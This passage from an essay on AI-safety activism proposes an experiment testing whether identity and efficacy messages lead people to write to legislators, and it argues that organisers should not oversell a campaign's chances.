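The studies of robot workers found that a machine can make human beings seem more alike. Rivalry with China divides people again, so the identity a warning brings to mind may depend on whether the threat is AI or a rival country. "No government could control this" encourages people to think of themselves as humans, while "whoever builds it first will rule the world" encourages them to think of themselves as Americans or Chinese. This is an inference, but researchers could easily test it by giving people one sentence or the other and asking whether their country should slow down.

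National identity could also encourage restraint. SIMPEA predicts that loyal citizens follow whatever they take to be their nation's norm, so citizens proud of their country's safety standards might want it to lead other countries in caution. Fritsche made a similar argument about nations and climate policy.

### An experiment with letters to legislators

A randomised experiment could show whether identity and efficacy messages move people to act on AI, and whether each works better when combined with the other. Researchers would recruit American adults from both parties and show everyone the same short account of how AI might escape human control, along with the finding that about eight in ten Americans want the government to prevent this. Everyone would see that figure because, if only the identity message included it, that message would also be a message about norms.

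They would then assign people at random to one of four versions. One would add an identity message, addressing readers as part of a community of citizens who want humans to stay in charge, whether or not they use AI. Another would add an efficacy message about what political opposition has achieved. For example, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recounts that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws after members of both parties revolted. A third version would contain both messages, and the last would contain neutral text of the same length.

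Finally, everyone could write a letter that the researchers would actually forward to their representative, and the main outcome would be the share of people who sent one. In the climate megastudy, 41% of the control group wrote one. If the AI figure is similar, detecting a rise from 41% to 46% between two versions with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 1,540 people in each, or 6,160 in all. A five-point rise is an ambitious target, since the best climate message raised the share only to about 47%.

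The table shows invented results in which the messages strengthen each other.

| | No efficacy message | Efficacy message |
|---|---|---|
| No identity message | 41% | 44% |
| Identity message | 44% | 52% |

Each message alone adds 3 points. If their effects added up, the two together would produce 47%, so the remaining 5 points come from the combination, as SIMPEA would predict. But the estimate of this interaction depends on all four percentages, each with its own sampling error. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 3,100 people in each version, or 12,400 altogether. With 6,160, researchers could detect an average effect of about 3.5 points for either message but would probably miss the interaction. *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action* used a similar approach to separate emotional engagement from efficacy cues, but its sample of 1,986 Americans would be too small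 here.

A separate group should read the same versions and rate their identification and efficacy beliefs without being asked for a letter. Their ratings would show whether each message changed the belief it was meant to change. They would also provide evidence on the dispute between SIMCA and EMSICA by showing whether the identity message raised confidence in the group and whether the efficacy message raised identification. A question from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on whether one's country should work with others even if that means giving up some sovereignty, could show whether either message made people more nationalistic.

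Coders who don't know which version a person read should also record what each letter asks for. If the identity message doubled the number of letters but most of them complained about data centres, that would support critics of mass campaigning. The researchers should invite everyone to write again two weeks later, since the effects of the climate messages seem to have faded by then.

People in a paid survey are already at a keyboard with time to spare, so the result would be a poor guide to how many letters a real campaign could expect. PauseAI UK could run a field version by randomly assigning the tens of thousands of people who signed up in September to receive different emails asking them to write to their MPs. If only 2% would normally write, detecting a rise to 3% would take about 3,800 people for each version, or about 15,300 in all, which a list of that size might supply. These are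 also the people the campaign most needs to understand, because they care enough to sign up but have mostly gone no further.

### How much hope is honest?

If confidence makes people act, organisers have a motive to promise more than the evidence supports. The most effective climate message in the megastudy told readers that activism works. Nobody can yet say that AI activism works, because campaigns have won some signatures and meetings but have not slowed the development of advanced models.

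Exaggerating a campaign's chances matters more when people give up more because of it, so organisers owe people more candour when they ask more of them. If organisers say a campaign has an even chance when they privately think it has one in twenty, someone who spends ten minutes writing a letter as a result has lost little. A volunteer who leaves a job has lost a great deal, and might have chosen differently if they had known the organisers' real estimate.

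They also have an honest argument for joining a campaign that will probably fail. Olson conceded that a tiny increase in the chance of success can be worth the effort if the prize is large enough. Suppose that victory would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and that each participant adds one chance in 30,000 of victory, the invented figure from the earlier example. With eight billion people alive, each participant would save about 2,700 lives on average. But nobody knows the real probabilities, and the same arithmetic could justify asking volunteers for almost anything. An organiser who uses it to press an exhausted member to work another weekend is misusing it.

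Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, raises a different objection in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but he distrusts organisations that survey the public for whatever will turn it against AI. He is referring to the British message research, and he thinks people already overestimate the environmental damage data centres do. Companies test their messages too, and it isn't deceitful to learn which true statement people listen to. But his criticism does apply to a campaigner who is worried about extinction but talks about water because water scores 100, especially if the campaigner doubts the figures.

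Overselling could also hurt the movement itself. *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (2024) states its finding in its title, and in Carvacho and colleagues' first experiment, news of failure seemed to discourage sympathisers in particular. If a leader promises a pause by a certain date and none comes, the failure will be incontrovertible. Any organisers who feel they have too little time left to worry about disillusioned members in five years still have a reason not to oversell. Journalists and legislators check claims within days, and a small movement that depends on experts' warnings needs to avoid a reputation for exaggerating.

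An organiser can say, for instance, that a team of three at ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures, but that the government's AI bill still stalled. The organiser can add that an MP who has never received a letter about AI might notice the first ten.
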